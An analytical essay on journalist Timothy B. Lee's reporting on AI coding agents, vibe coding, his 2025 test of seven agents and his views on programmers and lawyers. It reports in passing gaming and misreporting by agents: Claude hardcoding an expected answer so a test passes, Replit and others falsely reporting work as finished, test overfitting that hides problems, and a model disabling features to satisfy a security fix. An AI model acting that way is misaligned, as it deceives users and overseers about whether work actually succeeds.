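# Timothy B. Lee on AI coding assistants and vibe coding

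## Lee and the coding tools of spring 2025

Timothy B. Lee is a technology journalist who writes Understanding AI, a newsletter about how artificial intelligence works and how it affects the economy. Since 2025 he has paid particular attention to AI systems that write code. He has tried the tools, interviewed people who use them at work, and argued that programmers will remain necessary even as the tools improve. He expects something similar in other professions, including law.

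Lee started the newsletter Understanding AI in 2023, according to the podcast Urgent Futures, and its home page now advertises more than 390,000 subscribers. *About Timothy B. Lee* lists earlier jobs at the Washington Post, Vox.com and Ars Technica, and a master's degree in computer science from Princeton. He works on the newsletter full-time and reports having no outside investors or donors, which is relevant because he ranks commercial products.

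He has also written software. At Princeton, he and two colleagues, Harlan Yu and Steve Schultze, developed RECAP, a Firefox extension that Free Law Project (2009) announced as a public beta. PACER, the online records system of the US federal courts, charges for documents. When a RECAP user bought one, the extension sent a copy to a free archive, and it alerted users when the archive already held a document they were about to buy. Lee also spent a summer as an intern at Google, but he told the Princeton Alumni Weekly that he was more excited to go home in the evenings and write blog posts. He is a trained programmer who chose to work as a reporter, and his training matters for the test of seven coding agents he ran in June 2025, in which he played a novice and refused to look at any code. He still knew what a sensible request to a computer looks like, so a real beginner would probably have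 done somewhat worse.

### Agents, context windows and vibe coding

A coding agent is a language model with access to files and tools that repeatedly writes code, runs it, reads the results and tries again. With an ordinary chatbot, the person has to copy the code out, run it and report any errors. Boris Cherny, the lead engineer of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, described a small example on the Latent Space podcast episode *Claude Code*. He gave the agent a picture of the web page he wanted, and its first version "sort of worked". He then told it to look at its page in a browser and keep revising until the page matched the picture, which took three or four rounds. The result depends on how good the check is, though. The same conversation includes a case in which Claude got a test to pass by writing the expected answer straight into the program.

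The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once. It is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it has to hold the user's instructions, the code, the error messages and the conversation so far. The limits in spring 2025 were tight enough to matter. Understanding AI's *What I learned trying seven coding agents* reports a limit of 200,000 tokens for free accounts on Bolt.new, a popular tool, and 500,000 for paid ones. That August, Anthropic raised the limit for Claude Sonnet 4 to a million (Willison 2025). Agents can work around the limit. Claude Code, for example, searches a project and opens only the parts it needs. When a session grows too long, it has the model summarize the earlier messages and continues from the summary. Cat Wu, the product manager for Claude Code, told Latent Space that after a few such summaries the user's original intent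 may not come through as strongly.

Vibe coding means making software by telling an AI what to build, without reading the code it writes. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, coined the phrase in a February 2025 post, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. Karpathy described speaking his requests aloud, accepting every change unread, and pasting error messages back in without comment. If the model could not fix a bug, he worked around it or asked for random changes until it went away. He thought this "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects".

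Karpathy is an expert who chose not to read the code. The companies that adopted his phrase "vibe coding" were selling largely to people who couldn't read code, and who have no other way to fix a problem when random changes fail.

### The survey of May 2025

Lee (2025) surveyed these products in *Claude-powered coding tools are poised to transform programming* on 29 May 2025, a week after Anthropic released its Claude 4 models. He divided them into two categories by intended customer. Others used more categories that spring, including Latent Space, which counted four kinds of tool.

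Lee's first group of tools is for people who cannot program. Bolt.new and Lovable turn a plain-English description into a working web application. His second group is for experienced programmers. Cursor is a code editor with a built-in language model, and it shows the programmer the files and the proposed changes. Claude Code runs in a terminal, a text window where programmers type commands. It can run commands itself and see every file in the folder where it starts.

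Part of the difference comes from the work of setting up a computer to run code, which has little to do with AI. Eric Simons, chief executive of StackBlitz, the company behind Bolt.new, said in late 2024 on Latent Space's *Bolt.new, Flow Engineering for Code Agents, and >$8m ARR in 2 months* (ARR is annual recurring revenue) that this is the hardest step for a beginner. StackBlitz had spent seven years building a programming environment that runs inside a browser tab. Working programmers felt no great need for it because they already had an environment on their own machines, but people who had never programmed did need one, and they started using StackBlitz's once a model could write the code for them.

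Lee's division is a fair guide to what each product requires of its users but a poorer guide to who uses it, because people cross the line in both directions. Simons saw developers start projects in Bolt and then move them to Cursor, and he also saw many people with no real programming background struggling to build applications in Cursor. According to Cherny, a designer at Anthropic who does not code was using Claude Code to submit pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code).

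Lee credits the success of both groups to one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024. The tools in his survey are largely interfaces to a model that someone else trained, so a single release could improve competing products at once. As a newer example, Lee cites an announcement from the week he was writing, in which the head of Lovable said that Claude 4 had "erased most of Lovable's errors" and included a chart showing syntax errors falling steeply after the switch.

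The history of Bolt supports him. Simons told Latent Space that his company tried to build the product in early 2024 but shelved it because the best models of the time did not write accurate enough code. It started again after a preview of newer models, which he did not name. According to Contrary Research, an investor's research page, StackBlitz got early access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, committed to the project in July and launched in October. Karpathy also named Cursor with Sonnet in his post as the combination that made vibe coding possible. Willison (2025) wrote in September of that year that GPT-5 was the first model from another company that felt truly competitive with Claude for code since the June 2024 release. So it seems right that Bolt could not have existed without a model of about this quality, though its running in a browser tab partly explains why beginners in particular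 took to it.

### A prototype at Gloo

Lee's main example is Anthony Jantzi, a product manager at Gloo, a startup that makes software for churches and other Christian organizations. A product manager decides what a product should do, and engineers build it. Jantzi used to test his ideas with mockups made in Figma, a design program. The mockups looked like the real website and users could click around in them, but many of the features did not work. Gloo's site includes a chatbot, but users could not chat with it in a Figma mockup. Jantzi could ask people what they thought of a layout, but he found it "impossible to get any kind of good feedback" on whether a new function was useful to them.

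With Bolt he built a fully functional clone of Gloo's website in a few weeks. He now adds features to the clone by describing them in English, then watches how a potential user responds. He tells Gloo's engineers about a feature only if people want it, and they then build it into the real product.

Prototyping saves time overall if it exposes enough unwanted ideas. Suppose a feature takes *c* of engineers' time to build properly and *p* to prototype, and testing the prototypes exposes a share *r* of all ideas as unwanted. Building *N* ideas without testing takes *Nc*. Prototyping them all and building the survivors takes *Np* + *N*(1 − *r*)*c*, which is less whenever *p* is smaller than *rc*. If a feature takes three weeks of engineering and users turn down one idea in three, prototyping saves time as long as each prototype takes less than a week. (These numbers are invented and leave out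 the few weeks Jantzi initially spent on the clone.) Figma mockups were already quick to make, so *p* was low before Bolt. But a mockup that does nothing can only expose bad layouts. Bolt mainly raised *r* at Gloo, because Jantzi can now find out that a function is unwanted before anyone builds it properly.

Engineers still handle the other term, *N*(1 − *r*)*c*. Jantzi told Lee that he would not use Bolt or any other vibe coding tool for a product that ships. The result was less robust than an actual app, he said, and with any real volume of users "it would fall over". A prototype has to work for only one person at a time, with its maker close by, while production software has to work for all its users at once, including those who do things nobody planned for. Jantzi's limit is close to the one Karpathy set in February, though a product test is much more useful to a company than a weekend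 project.

Simons, who sells Bolt, assured Lee that Gloo was typical. His later account of the business is more persuasive because part of it is unflattering. In *Eric Simons, CEO of Bolt, on consumer vs. B2B vibe coding*, he told Jan-Erik Asplund that people building personal apps for fun quickly left the service, and that the company turned toward product and engineering teams, customers like Jantzi. Professional programmers were picking up the same habit. Cherny told Latent Space that for some problems he used to write a long design document first, but now he has Claude Code build three versions of a feature and keeps the one he likes.

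Prototypes have since become faster to make. Anthropic's *Q&A* with Spotify's chief architect reports that a working prototype there takes an hour or two, although the piece is a vendor's promotional material, and prototyping a single idea is a smaller job than copying a whole website. Turning a prototype into a product has been harder to speed up. In *Sorry skeptics, AI really is changing the programming profession*, Lee (2026) still found that agents could not consistently turn one prompt into production-ready software.

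### Anthropic's estimates of its own productivity

Whether AI also lowers *c*, the cost of building the real thing, depends on the tools for programmers. Lee quotes Anthropic's staff on this. Cherny estimated that Claude Code had doubled his own productivity ("probably 2x") and had probably increased some colleagues' tenfold, while others had not yet worked out how to use it. Wu described meetings in which someone from sales or compliance asks for a feature, Cherny asks a few questions, and ten minutes later he has built it.

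These are a vendor's estimates about its own product, and Cherny offered them more tentatively than Lee's quotation suggests. When the host of the Latent Space podcast asked for a credible number from users outside Anthropic, Cherny replied that the company was still working on one. He gave his own 2x figure "anecdotally", guessed about 10% for people who use the tool for little more than commit messages (the short notes that describe a change), and ended with "I think we need to study more". Lee leaves out the 10% figure and the caveat.

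It is also unclear what had doubled. Cherny called lines of code the least terrible measure available. Wu wanted to measure the time from the first draft of a change to its acceptance, and the number of features that no one would otherwise have built. These measures can change by different amounts. Much of the extra work she described consisted of small fixes that would have sat in a backlog, and an engineer who clears twice as many of them has not necessarily produced twice the value. The team's other figure, that Claude Code had written about 80% of its own code, measures its share of the writing rather than the team's speed, and people still reviewed the results.

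The estimates came from Anthropic's engineers, who use the tool for free. The Claude Code team also works on a young program that Cherny said it rewrites from scratch every three or four weeks, while a programmer at a bank may have to work with twenty-year-old software. Cherny had also watched users of all levels and found that those who prompt well get much more out of the agent. Lee came to the same opinion. In a remark that Willison quoted in June 2026, he compared the idea that using language models takes no skill to the idea that managers have nothing to learn because employees do as they are told.

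Anthropic later made its claim measurable. WorkOS, a software company that published notes on a later interview with Cherny, reports that productivity per engineer rose 200%, or tripled, as measured by merges (accepted changes) per engineer per day. But the figure comes from the company selling the tool, and it counts a one-line fix the same as a new feature. Independent measurements came later and are a better guide.

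After several weeks of conversations with developers and product managers, Lee concluded in May 2025 that "we're on the verge of dramatic changes in the way people create software". He didn't say when the changes would happen or estimate their size. Jantzi's work is decent evidence for the forecast, since he was doing something he previously couldn't have done without engineers. Cherny's multiples are much weaker evidence. The forecast is about how people make software, and is compatible with either more or fewer employed programmers.

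## Lee's test of seven coding agents, June 2025

Lee's May survey relied largely on what users and vendors told him. At the end of June 2025 he tried seven coding agents himself, because he believed nobody could truly understand a tool without using it. Understanding AI published the results on the last day of a week of articles about agents. The day before, in *Computer-use agents seem like a dead end*, Lee (2025) had been much more pessimistic about systems that operate ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard.

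### The task

Lee thinks language models tend to do well on "canned" problems and worse on complicated real ones, so he tested the agents on real data. He gave them two spreadsheets about crashes involving Waymo's driverless taxis, one from Waymo and the other from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator. Each agent had to merge the two and build a website where visitors could search, sort and browse the crashes.

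Building a web page that displays a table is routine. Merging the two files is harder, because two organizations rarely record the same event in the same way. A program has to match the rows that describe the same crash, put dates and places into one format, and handle unmatched rows sensibly. The page can look fine even if one of these steps goes wrong.

Lee knew this subject well. Boing Boing's *Waymo robotaxis drive better than humans* (2025) describes an analysis of Waymo's crashes that he had published in March. In the test, he acted as a novice only in programming. He gave the agents high-level instructions and told them when something on the screen was wrong, but he never looked at the code to find out why.

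### Results

Lee had included Bolt.new, Lovable, Cursor and Claude Code in his May survey. For this test he added Replit, a service for building and hosting software in a web browser; Windsurf, a code editor similar to Cursor; and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The table lists all seven in Lee's order, from least to most successful.

| Agent | Mainly for | What Lee got | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
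| Bolt.new | Non-programmers | Nothing | It stopped immediately at its size limit |
| Replit | Non-programmers | A site that never loaded | It worked for 17 minutes, reported that the site was ready, and could not repair it |
| Lovable | Non-programmers | An attractive site with most of the data | The date column read "N/A" despite repeated requests |
| Windsurf | Programmers | A basic working site, sooner than any other agent | The menu for filtering by injury severity never worked properly |
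| Codex | Programmers | A working site that lacked polish | It showed every column, so the page was several times wider than the browser window |
| Cursor | Programmers | A nice-looking site that was easy to change | Setup had several false starts, and the first site hung on "loading" |
| Claude Code | Programmers | The best site, almost straight through | Very little |

With Cursor and Claude Code, Lee could ask for a new feature or a different design and often get it on the first try. He called this "the vibe-coding dream", and only these two achieved it.

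Codex's problem was mostly poor judgment. One of the spreadsheets had dozens of columns, and the other agents that built a site each picked a few, such as location, date and injury severity, without being told to. Lee spent several minutes trying to tidy up Codex's version, but it still had more quirks than the others.

Lee had ruled out looking at the code, so he could explain only Bolt's failure. Some of the other bugs may have been trivial. A column of missing dates, for instance, often means the dates were in a format the program wasn't written to read. A programmer would check for that early, but Lee, playing a novice, could only keep asking Lovable to fix it.

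### Why Bolt.new stopped

Lee concluded that his spreadsheets were too large for Bolt's context window. It doesn't take an enormous file to exceed it. A table with 1,500 rows and 60 columns has 90,000 cells, and at three tokens per cell it comes to 270,000 tokens, already past Bolt's limit of 200,000 for free accounts, before the model has written any code. (The table is invented. Lee does not give the size of his files.)

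Agents with tools for searching files, such as Claude Code, avoid the problem. Bolt didn't seem to have such tools, according to Lee. With them, a model can look at the column names and a few sample rows, write a short program that merges the two files, and run it. The program goes through every row in the computer's memory. The model reads only what the program prints, perhaps a row count or an error message, so a file can be many times larger than the context window. But a model that has read only twenty rows will miss an oddity in row 900 unless the program's output reveals it.

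Bolt's failure is weak evidence about the language model inside it. Lynch (2026), in *Why Are Coding Agents So Dumb?*, distinguishes the model, which produces text, from the agent software, which connects that text to files and commands. Lee had described Bolt in May as one of the products that Claude made possible, yet Claude Code came first in his test. Lee doesn't record which model each product was using, so his test ranks whole products and can't show how much of the gap between Lovable and Claude Code came from the model.

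False reports of success like Replit's were common at the time. The agent Lynch used in February 2025 often said a task was finished when it had barely started the work.

### "It still doesn't work, try it again"

The amount of trial and error surprised Lee. Many times he reported a bug, the agent attempted a repair, and he replied that it still didn't work. Sometimes this went on for five or ten rounds, with the agent apparently trying a different approach each time. The agent sometimes succeeded eventually, but Lee also ran into bugs that Lovable, Replit and Windsurf never fixed.

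A novice can't tell the two kinds of bug apart at first. Suppose an agent can never fix half of all bugs, and has a one-in-five chance of fixing each of the others on any attempt. (Again, the numbers are invented.) The probability that the agent can't fix a given bug rises from 50% to about 75% after five failures, and to about 90% after ten. Giving up at that point is reasonable, but the user has learned nothing about the cause. An experienced programmer can read the code, find out what is wrong and give the agent a more detailed instruction, which changes the odds on the next attempt. Lee thought unfixable bugs were "not a big deal" for such a person and potentially "a huge headache" for anyone else.

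Knowing how a program is structured can help even a user who doesn't know the programming language. One reader of the article, who was over 81, had used ChatGPT to convert his old Windows utilities into JavaScript, which he had never learned. He credited his success to his detailed knowledge of the original programs' structure, which let him write precise prompts.

### Ease of use against power

Lee also saw a tradeoff between ease of use and power. Bolt, Lovable and Replit are meant to build a whole website from a single prompt. He found the results stunning when this worked, but all three struggled with anything too ambitious or unusual. Claude Code and Codex were more versatile, but required an API key (a code that gives a program paid access to a model) and some familiarity with the Unix command line.

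In Lee's test, the three products for non-programmers took the bottom three places, which would happen only one time in 35 if the order were random. But he tested only one task, and it included large data files, which Bolt could not handle. Anthony Jantzi had built a working clone of Gloo's website with Bolt that spring, so a task without big spreadsheets might have produced a different order.

A product also probably does not have to be weak to be easy to use. Bolt could not search a file in pieces, and adding that feature would not have made it harder for beginners. In January 2026 Anthropic released Cowork, a version of Claude Code for non-programmers that looks much like an ordinary chatbot. In *How shifting risk to users makes Claude Code more powerful*, Lee (2026) wrote that many people still found the command line confusing or even intimidating. By then he thought the main difference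 between Claude Code and web-based chatbots was their approach to risk and responsibility, rather than any particular feature. That seems closer to the truth than the tradeoff he described in June 2025, because an agent that can run commands on someone's own computer can do both more useful work and more damage.

### Limits of the test

Lee ran the test alone, used one task, and did not repeat any of the runs. Language models can respond differently to the same prompt, so a second run might have gone better for Replit or worse for Cursor. The gap between a working site and no site probably reflects a real difference between the agents, at least on this task. I would put little weight on the ranking of Cursor and Claude Code relative to each other.

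Lee's effort also varied between products. He got Cursor past a site that didn't load, but gave up on Replit after asking many times. He did not count his prompts or set a time limit. Real users behave this way, but it makes the products harder to compare.

Lee gave the agents no guidance about which software to use, which he acknowledged made their work harder. Several times Cursor tried to run programs that were not on his laptop, then found an alternative or installed the missing one. Professionals often write such guidance down, and Aaron Votre, a programmer Lee interviewed for the same article, had a file of it hundreds of lines long. Leaving it out weakens the test as a measure of how good the agents can be, but it was the right choice for testing how far a beginner can get, since a beginner wouldn't know what to put in the file.

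The task also favored the agents because the project was new. ezyang (2025) pointed out in *Vibe coding case study* that vibe coding suits brand-new projects, because on an established one somebody else normally has to review all the code. Lee's site had no other contributors and was "quite modest as programming projects go", but five of the seven agents still fell short of what he wanted.

Lee also did not look at the code from his seven attempts. A reader asked whether it would cause problems six months later, when somebody needed to change it. Lee agreed that vibe-coding tools were good for prototypes and unsuitable for production software, but he had to rely on Votre's experience to discuss code quality.

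### A site that looks right

Another reader asked to see the best websites. Lee replied in the comments on Understanding AI that he had thought about publishing them but worried that the data might be inaccurate, which would be unfair to Waymo. He had not noticed any errors, but he "didn't check it super carefully". He connected this to his article's argument that it is fairly easy to get a coding agent to make something that looks "superficially right", but that being confident it is correct takes extra work.

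Claude Code "did the best job" in the sense that its site worked smoothly and responded well to requests, but nobody established that its crash records were right. Every failure in the table was visible on the screen. Lovable's missing dates, for example, were obvious because the column showed "N/A". If Lovable had swapped the day and the month instead, the site would have looked better, but the wrong dates would have been worse than missing ones.

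Small errors would matter with this data. According to Boing Boing, Lee's March analysis found 38 crashes with an alleged injury or an airbag deployment, and only one was unquestionably Waymo's fault. If a faulty merge counted three of those crashes twice, the total would rise by 8%, and someone scrolling through the page would probably not notice.

Good test results can also mislead. A reader of Understanding AI who used Cursor described refining a unit test, an automatic check of one small piece of a program. The result kept improving, but partway through, the reader realized that the work was overfitting to that one test and that the code was hiding problems.

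Lee argues more broadly that people will still have to tell agents precisely what they want and then judge the result. His unpublished websites are good evidence that people must judge the result, because even the most successful run produced a site he was unwilling to publish. They are weaker evidence that the judge has to be a programmer. Lee could have compared a sample of rows with the original spreadsheets, or the total number of serious crashes with his own figure of 38, without reading any code. Other faults, such as security holes, may never be visible on the page, and finding them usually does take technical knowledge.

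### Later tests

Lee ranked the products as they were in June 2025, and he does not appear to have published another hands-on coding test since. For his February 2026 article on the programming profession, he talked to more than a dozen programmers and managers and concluded that people still had to verify code after an agent generated it, which was also his earlier view. Understanding AI (2026) ran no headlines announcing a new test between June and early August of that year. The closest was a July article by his colleague Kai Williams about an OpenAI model that beat top human programmers in a competition.

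Later testing by others suggests that Lee's ranking did not last. In December 2025 Ars Technica asked four agents to build a web version of Minesweeper with sound effects, touchscreen support and a new twist on the rules. Codex came first and Google's Gemini CLI came last, with Claude Code in between, according to Tom's Hardware's *Turns out AI can actually build competent Minesweeper clones*. The two tests are not directly comparable, because Minesweeper is closer to the "canned" problems that Lee had avoided. The agents have also changed a great deal. *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (Willison, 2026) counts three big jumps in ability, starting with Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

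Data work like Lee's has become ordinary enough to teach in an afternoon. *Coding agents for data analysis* (Willison, 2026) describes a three-hour workshop in which data journalists used Codex to explore, analyze and clean data. Together, the participants used $23 worth of tokens. Willison ran the workshop on preconfigured cloud computers, so they avoided the kind of installation trouble Lee had with Cursor on his laptop.

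The barrier for novices has fallen too. Casey Newton, a technology journalist who does not code, built a website with Claude Code in early 2026, as he recounts in Platformer's *The project that turned me into a Claude Code believer*. He then built a set of tools for his own work in a few days. He understood none of the code, and wrote in Platformer's *Claude Code for writers* that he was "not certain it matters". He may be right about tools that only he uses, since he is the one who suffers if they go wrong. But Lee would still have needed to check a public database of a company's crashes, even if a better agent had built it.

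## Why Lee expects programmers to remain, and what he infers for other work

After playing a novice and seeing where novices get stuck when vibe coding, Lee watched a professional use the same tools on a real project. Aaron Votre, a software developer at the disaster recovery startup Bright Harbor, used Cursor and Claude Code heavily and said they had dramatically increased his productivity. He relied on two methods that a novice would struggle to copy.

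### A guidance file and a reviewed plan

Bright Harbor keeps a guidance file, hundreds of lines long, that Claude Code reads with every task. According to Understanding AI, the file lists the software tools the company uses for various functions and includes advice like that it would give a new engineer. The instructions range from small details, such as sorting aliases alphabetically, to procedures, such as fixing each issue before moving on to the next.

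When the agent makes a mistake, someone at the company has to notice it, work out a rule that would have prevented it, and add the rule to the file. "Every time it does something wrong, we add to this," Votre told Lee. The correction doesn't change the model, so the company has to store the lesson where the agent will read it next time. Votre also said the file was why Claude was the best agent for his company, which had "the most set up for it". His preference therefore adds little support to Lee's ranking of the products.

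Votre also has the agent write a detailed plan before it starts, then corrects the plan and adds any context the agent lacked. This often reveals a vague instruction while he can still fix it by changing a sentence rather than undoing a day's worth of code. He still reviews all the finished code in the conventional way. Lee added in the comments on Understanding AI that Votre hadn't mentioned the agent's code being noticeably worse than code people write.

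Both methods depend on knowing the company's code. A plan to install a new component for handling dates looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know that the company already has one, or that the new one conflicts with its database. A person who can't tell what the agent did wrong also can't write a useful rule. In Lee's test, a novice could have written "the date column should contain dates", which describes the symptom and wouldn't have helped Lovable much.

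Some of this knowledge is about Bright Harbor rather than programming, though, and writing it down makes it available to others. Once the file reflects a few hundred corrections, a less experienced colleague could probably get decent results from it, a possibility Lee doesn't consider.

### English as the next programming language

Lee fits Votre's methods into a longer history. His argument in Understanding AI has roughly five steps:

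1. Early programmers wrote low-level operations such as add and multiply. From the 1950s, languages like Fortran and Cobol let them write higher-level instructions for the computer to translate into binary code. Python's libraries now let a few lines do what used to take many.
2. Coding agents continue this process. The programmer writes English, and the agent translates it into a language like Python or C++.
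3. Someone still has to work out what the computer should do and say so precisely enough for the computer to follow.
4. On a large project, that takes an orderly mind, care over details, a sense of what each choice costs and a thorough grasp of how computers work.
5. These are a programmer's skills, so large projects will continue to need programmers, even if most of them write in English.

He takes the idea from a remark by Andrej Karpathy: "The hottest new programming language is English." Willison's blog quotes a related point from Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, who noted that the complaint that AI coding "isn't real programming" has been made about every generation of tools since Fortran.

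Lee's conclusion depends mostly on step 4. Programmers survived earlier improvements in translation, which is some reason to expect them to survive this one, but it isn't evidence about who will be good at writing the English. The history also gives some reason to doubt that the last skill on Lee's list will remain necessary. Most Python programmers know much less about how a processor works than assembly programmers had to, because the layers underneath became reliable enough to ignore. The other three skills are not exclusive to programmers, since a hospital pharmacist has them too.

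Step 3 has better support. A programmer writing as pragdave argues in *It Still Takes a Programmer* that entering code never defined the job, and that programmers often translate between a messy world and a less forgiving one. One of Lee's readers recalled a class at a former employer that had analyzed its internal error reports and found that about two-thirds of the errors came from vague or self-contradictory specifications. That is a secondhand memory of one company, but vague instructions were evidently a problem long before language models.

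### The objection about compilers

A compiler translates a language like Fortran into machine code. One reader objected in the comments on Understanding AI that a coding agent is very different, because programmers almost never look at a compiler's output, while somebody has to read an agent's code and perhaps debug it. The reader thought a better comparison was managing "an army of junior developers", who take instructions in English and whose work needs review. Another reader argued that agents are less predictable than compilers. A print command in an ordinary language reliably becomes efficient machine code, but an agent's program can work and still be badly built, which people can only discover by reading the code.

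The instruction "remove duplicate customers" doesn't say which fields must match before two records count as the same customer, a detail the programmer would have to specify in Python. An agent given the English instruction therefore chooses a rule itself, and it may choose a different one another time.

Lee replied that he assumed many programmers in the 1950s and 1960s wrote partly in Fortran and partly in assembly, perhaps hand-coding the most speed-sensitive parts in assembly. He wrote that it would have made little sense to say that Fortran wasn't programming because a good Fortran programmer also had to know assembly. He likewise expects future programmers to mix English with languages like Python.

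That is a good answer to the complaint that prompting can't be programming if it requires knowing how to program, though Lee himself said that arguing over definitions wasn't very interesting. But his analogy doesn't address reliability. Fortran programmers could gradually stop reading assembly because a compiler follows fixed rules, and a bug in it needs fixing only once. Nobody has a comparable guarantee about an agent's choices. This weakness in the analogy supports Lee's conclusion that programmers will remain, since anyone who reviews Python needs to know Python. The reader who preferred the management comparison also pointed out that most people who manage individual developers are current or former programmers.

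By February 2026, Lee was reporting the same comparison. Jim Muller, a former Google manager, told him that Claude Code was like "a particularly reckless and nutty junior-level engineer". Lee wrote in that article that people still had to verify the code, make the big architectural decisions and write detailed instructions. This division of work sounds more like a senior engineer's relationship with a junior one than a programmer's relationship with a compiler.

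The same reader raised an exception to the management comparison. Google's head of search doesn't read or write code as part of the job, but the reader thought agents would need another leap, at least as big as the last one, before anyone could manage them that way. A different reader asked how hard it would be for a future agent to turn "I want a piece of software that does X" into the detailed English that today's agents need. Lee's point about Fortran doesn't answer this question, because an agent could plausibly make most of the technical choices itself and ask the customer about the rest. Somebody would still have to decide what the software is for, but that person might not be a programmer.

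A case from October 2026 supports both sides. Willison described a game developer named Jacob whose team gives its agents a lot of autonomy, which Jacob said Claude Fable 5 had made possible. Willison thought it was working surprisingly well, though he had trouble imagining it for software with higher stakes. But when the team had another model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, apply the fixes from a security review, everything stopped working because Astra had secured the insecure features by turning them off. The instruction hadn't said to keep the features working, which any person on the team would have taken for granted.

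### Lawyers

Lee ended his June 2025 article by extending the argument to other professions, with law as his example. He expects agents to help lawyers write briefs, revise contracts and review documents. But he thinks someone will still have to decide which jobs to give the agents and judge the results, and doing that well takes legal expertise. He therefore sees legal agents as tools for lawyers rather than replacements, "at least for the next few years", though he put no such limit on his claim about programmers.

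In *AI could be bad news for young lawyers* (2024), Lee told law students they had reason to be concerned, because AI might reduce demand for lawyers without eliminating it. In February 2026, he wrote that he didn't know how soon language models would automate the work of lawyers or financial analysts.

Judging the results may be even harder in law than in programming. A programmer can run a program to see what it does, but a contract may not be tested until the parties have a dispute years later. Justin Curl, a Harvard law student, interviewed ten lawyers for *AI is just starting to change the legal profession*, a guest post in Lee's newsletter. One senior associate told him that a junior colleague had used Microsoft's Copilot for an analysis that was vital to a case, and that double-checking it took longer than the AI had saved. AI-drafted emails were quick to check when the lawyer already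 knew what to say.

The interviews fit Lee's forecast quite well. One associate called AI "great for the first and last pass at things", but it was less useful in between, when lawyers decide which arguments to make. The sample was small, though, with only ten lawyers, many of them at large elite firms. An appellate lawyer with 30 years of experience commented that the interviewees were systematically underestimating the best models. Niko Grupen of Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, goes further in OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, saying the model finds unsupported assumptions the way a discerning lawyer would. Harvey has an interest in saying so, but if Grupen is right, agents are starting to make some of the judgments too.

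A partner told Curl that, in the longer term, junior lawyers who never do the work by hand may not learn enough to catch an agent's mistakes. Lee's argument relies on experts to supervise the agents, and today's experts learned mostly by doing the tasks that agents are now taking over. That might be one reason to read his claim about "the next few years" as applying only to that period.

Lawyers also have protection that programmers lack. In a research report discussed on a Lawfare podcast, Sayash Kapoor of Princeton and his co-authors argue that professional regulation and the adversarial nature of legal work may prevent dramatic cost savings. For example, if motions become cheaper to write, both sides in a lawsuit may write more of them. Lawyers could therefore keep their work for reasons largely unrelated to Lee's argument about expertise.

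### Computer-use agents

Lee was much less impressed by computer-use agents. He tried three, from Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese startup Manus, before he said on 26 June 2025 that they "seem like a dead end". OpenAI's Operator was the best. He gave it a shopping list of 16 items, and it misread "Bananas (5)" as 15 bananas and left out the Cheerios. After he corrected these errors, it still put only 13 of the 16 items into the cart. A second attempt took more than 30 minutes and several interventions, while Lee placed the same order himself in less than four minutes.

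He expected developers to fix these flaws. His more lasting objection was that having an agent click through a website wouldn't make the website better to use. On 22 July he reviewed Operator's successor, which combined a text browser, a graphical browser and a command line. Lee (2025) reported in *ChatGPT Agent* that it found 15 of the 16 groceries, all but the onions. A security monitor stopped it from opening the store's login page until Lee told it to let him log in. He called the new agent dramatically better than Operator but still not reliable enough to trust. He thought that even with a flawless version, he would have to write down which peanut butter he liked.

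Unstated preferences are a problem for coding agents too. Lee used the need for precise instructions to explain why programmers would remain, but he considered it a drawback of computer-use agents. The difference is probably how much work the instructions save. Describing every preference for a four-minute errand can take longer than the errand, whereas Votre's guidance file helps with every task. Lee also believed that coding agents already made programmers significantly more productive, and he saw no such benefit from an agent that buys groceries.

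Computer-use agents were also slow because they had to look at the screen, decide, click and look again, while a coding agent could write a whole program and run it in one go. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) found that model calls for planning and reflection took up 75% to 94% of the total time, and that these calls got slower as a task went on.

Lee expected AI agents to improve rapidly, and they have since become much better at short tasks. OSWorld is a benchmark of desktop tasks that take a person a median of about two minutes. When it was introduced, people completed 72.36% of the tasks and the best agent completed 12.24%, according to systems-analysis.ru. In July 2025 XLANG Lab, which maintains the benchmark, released a corrected version and still saw significant room for improvement toward human level. By June 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on the corrected version.

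Agents struggled with longer tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. One is an expense claim in which the agent has to find the right amount among messy receipts, trace an order through email and bank records, and respond to a new message that arrives partway through. The best performer, Opus 4.8, fully completed only 20.6% of the tasks. The agents could operate the software well enough, but they forgot constraints, missed new information, guessed when they should have asked the user, and skipped checks. Votre's plan and code review are meant to catch these faults.

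GPT-6 Astra did better that September. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) noted that the company was promoting the model's ability to use a computer. OpenAI reported a score of 72.6% on the *OSWorld 2.0* tasks that work offline, but this is a partial score, the average share of checkpoints passed, so it can't be compared with the 20.6%. Epoch AI explains that a task counts as complete only if the agent passes every checkpoint, and that there are about 27 per task. An agent with a 95% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints, independently of the others, would complete only a quarter of its tasks. (In practice failures cluster, so the relationship is looser.) The fairer comparison is with Opus 4.8's partial score of 54.8% on the full set, which still makes Astra's result a large gain in about ten weeks.

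Astra also took roughly 40 minutes per task in OpenAI's simulations, well under the human median for the full benchmark. With the groceries, the agent had been at least seven times slower than Lee. Bad outcomes have also become less common. On tasks that OpenAI chose to provoke misbehavior, their rate fell from 22.0% for the previous model to 2.4%. But CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* reports that technology experts advise people to think twice before handing over a credit card, even as big retailers embrace the idea of agents that shop.

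So "dead end" was too pessimistic about the technology, though Lee had a point about the products he tested. Broader agents can now operate a screen as one of their abilities. Willison describes these agents as a step beyond coding agents like Claude Code and Codex. MacStories' *Anthropic Introduces an In-App Browser for Claude Cowork* describes browsers inside both Cowork and its OpenAI rival, ChatGPT Work. These agents can also work with files and code, so they don't have to do everything by clicking.

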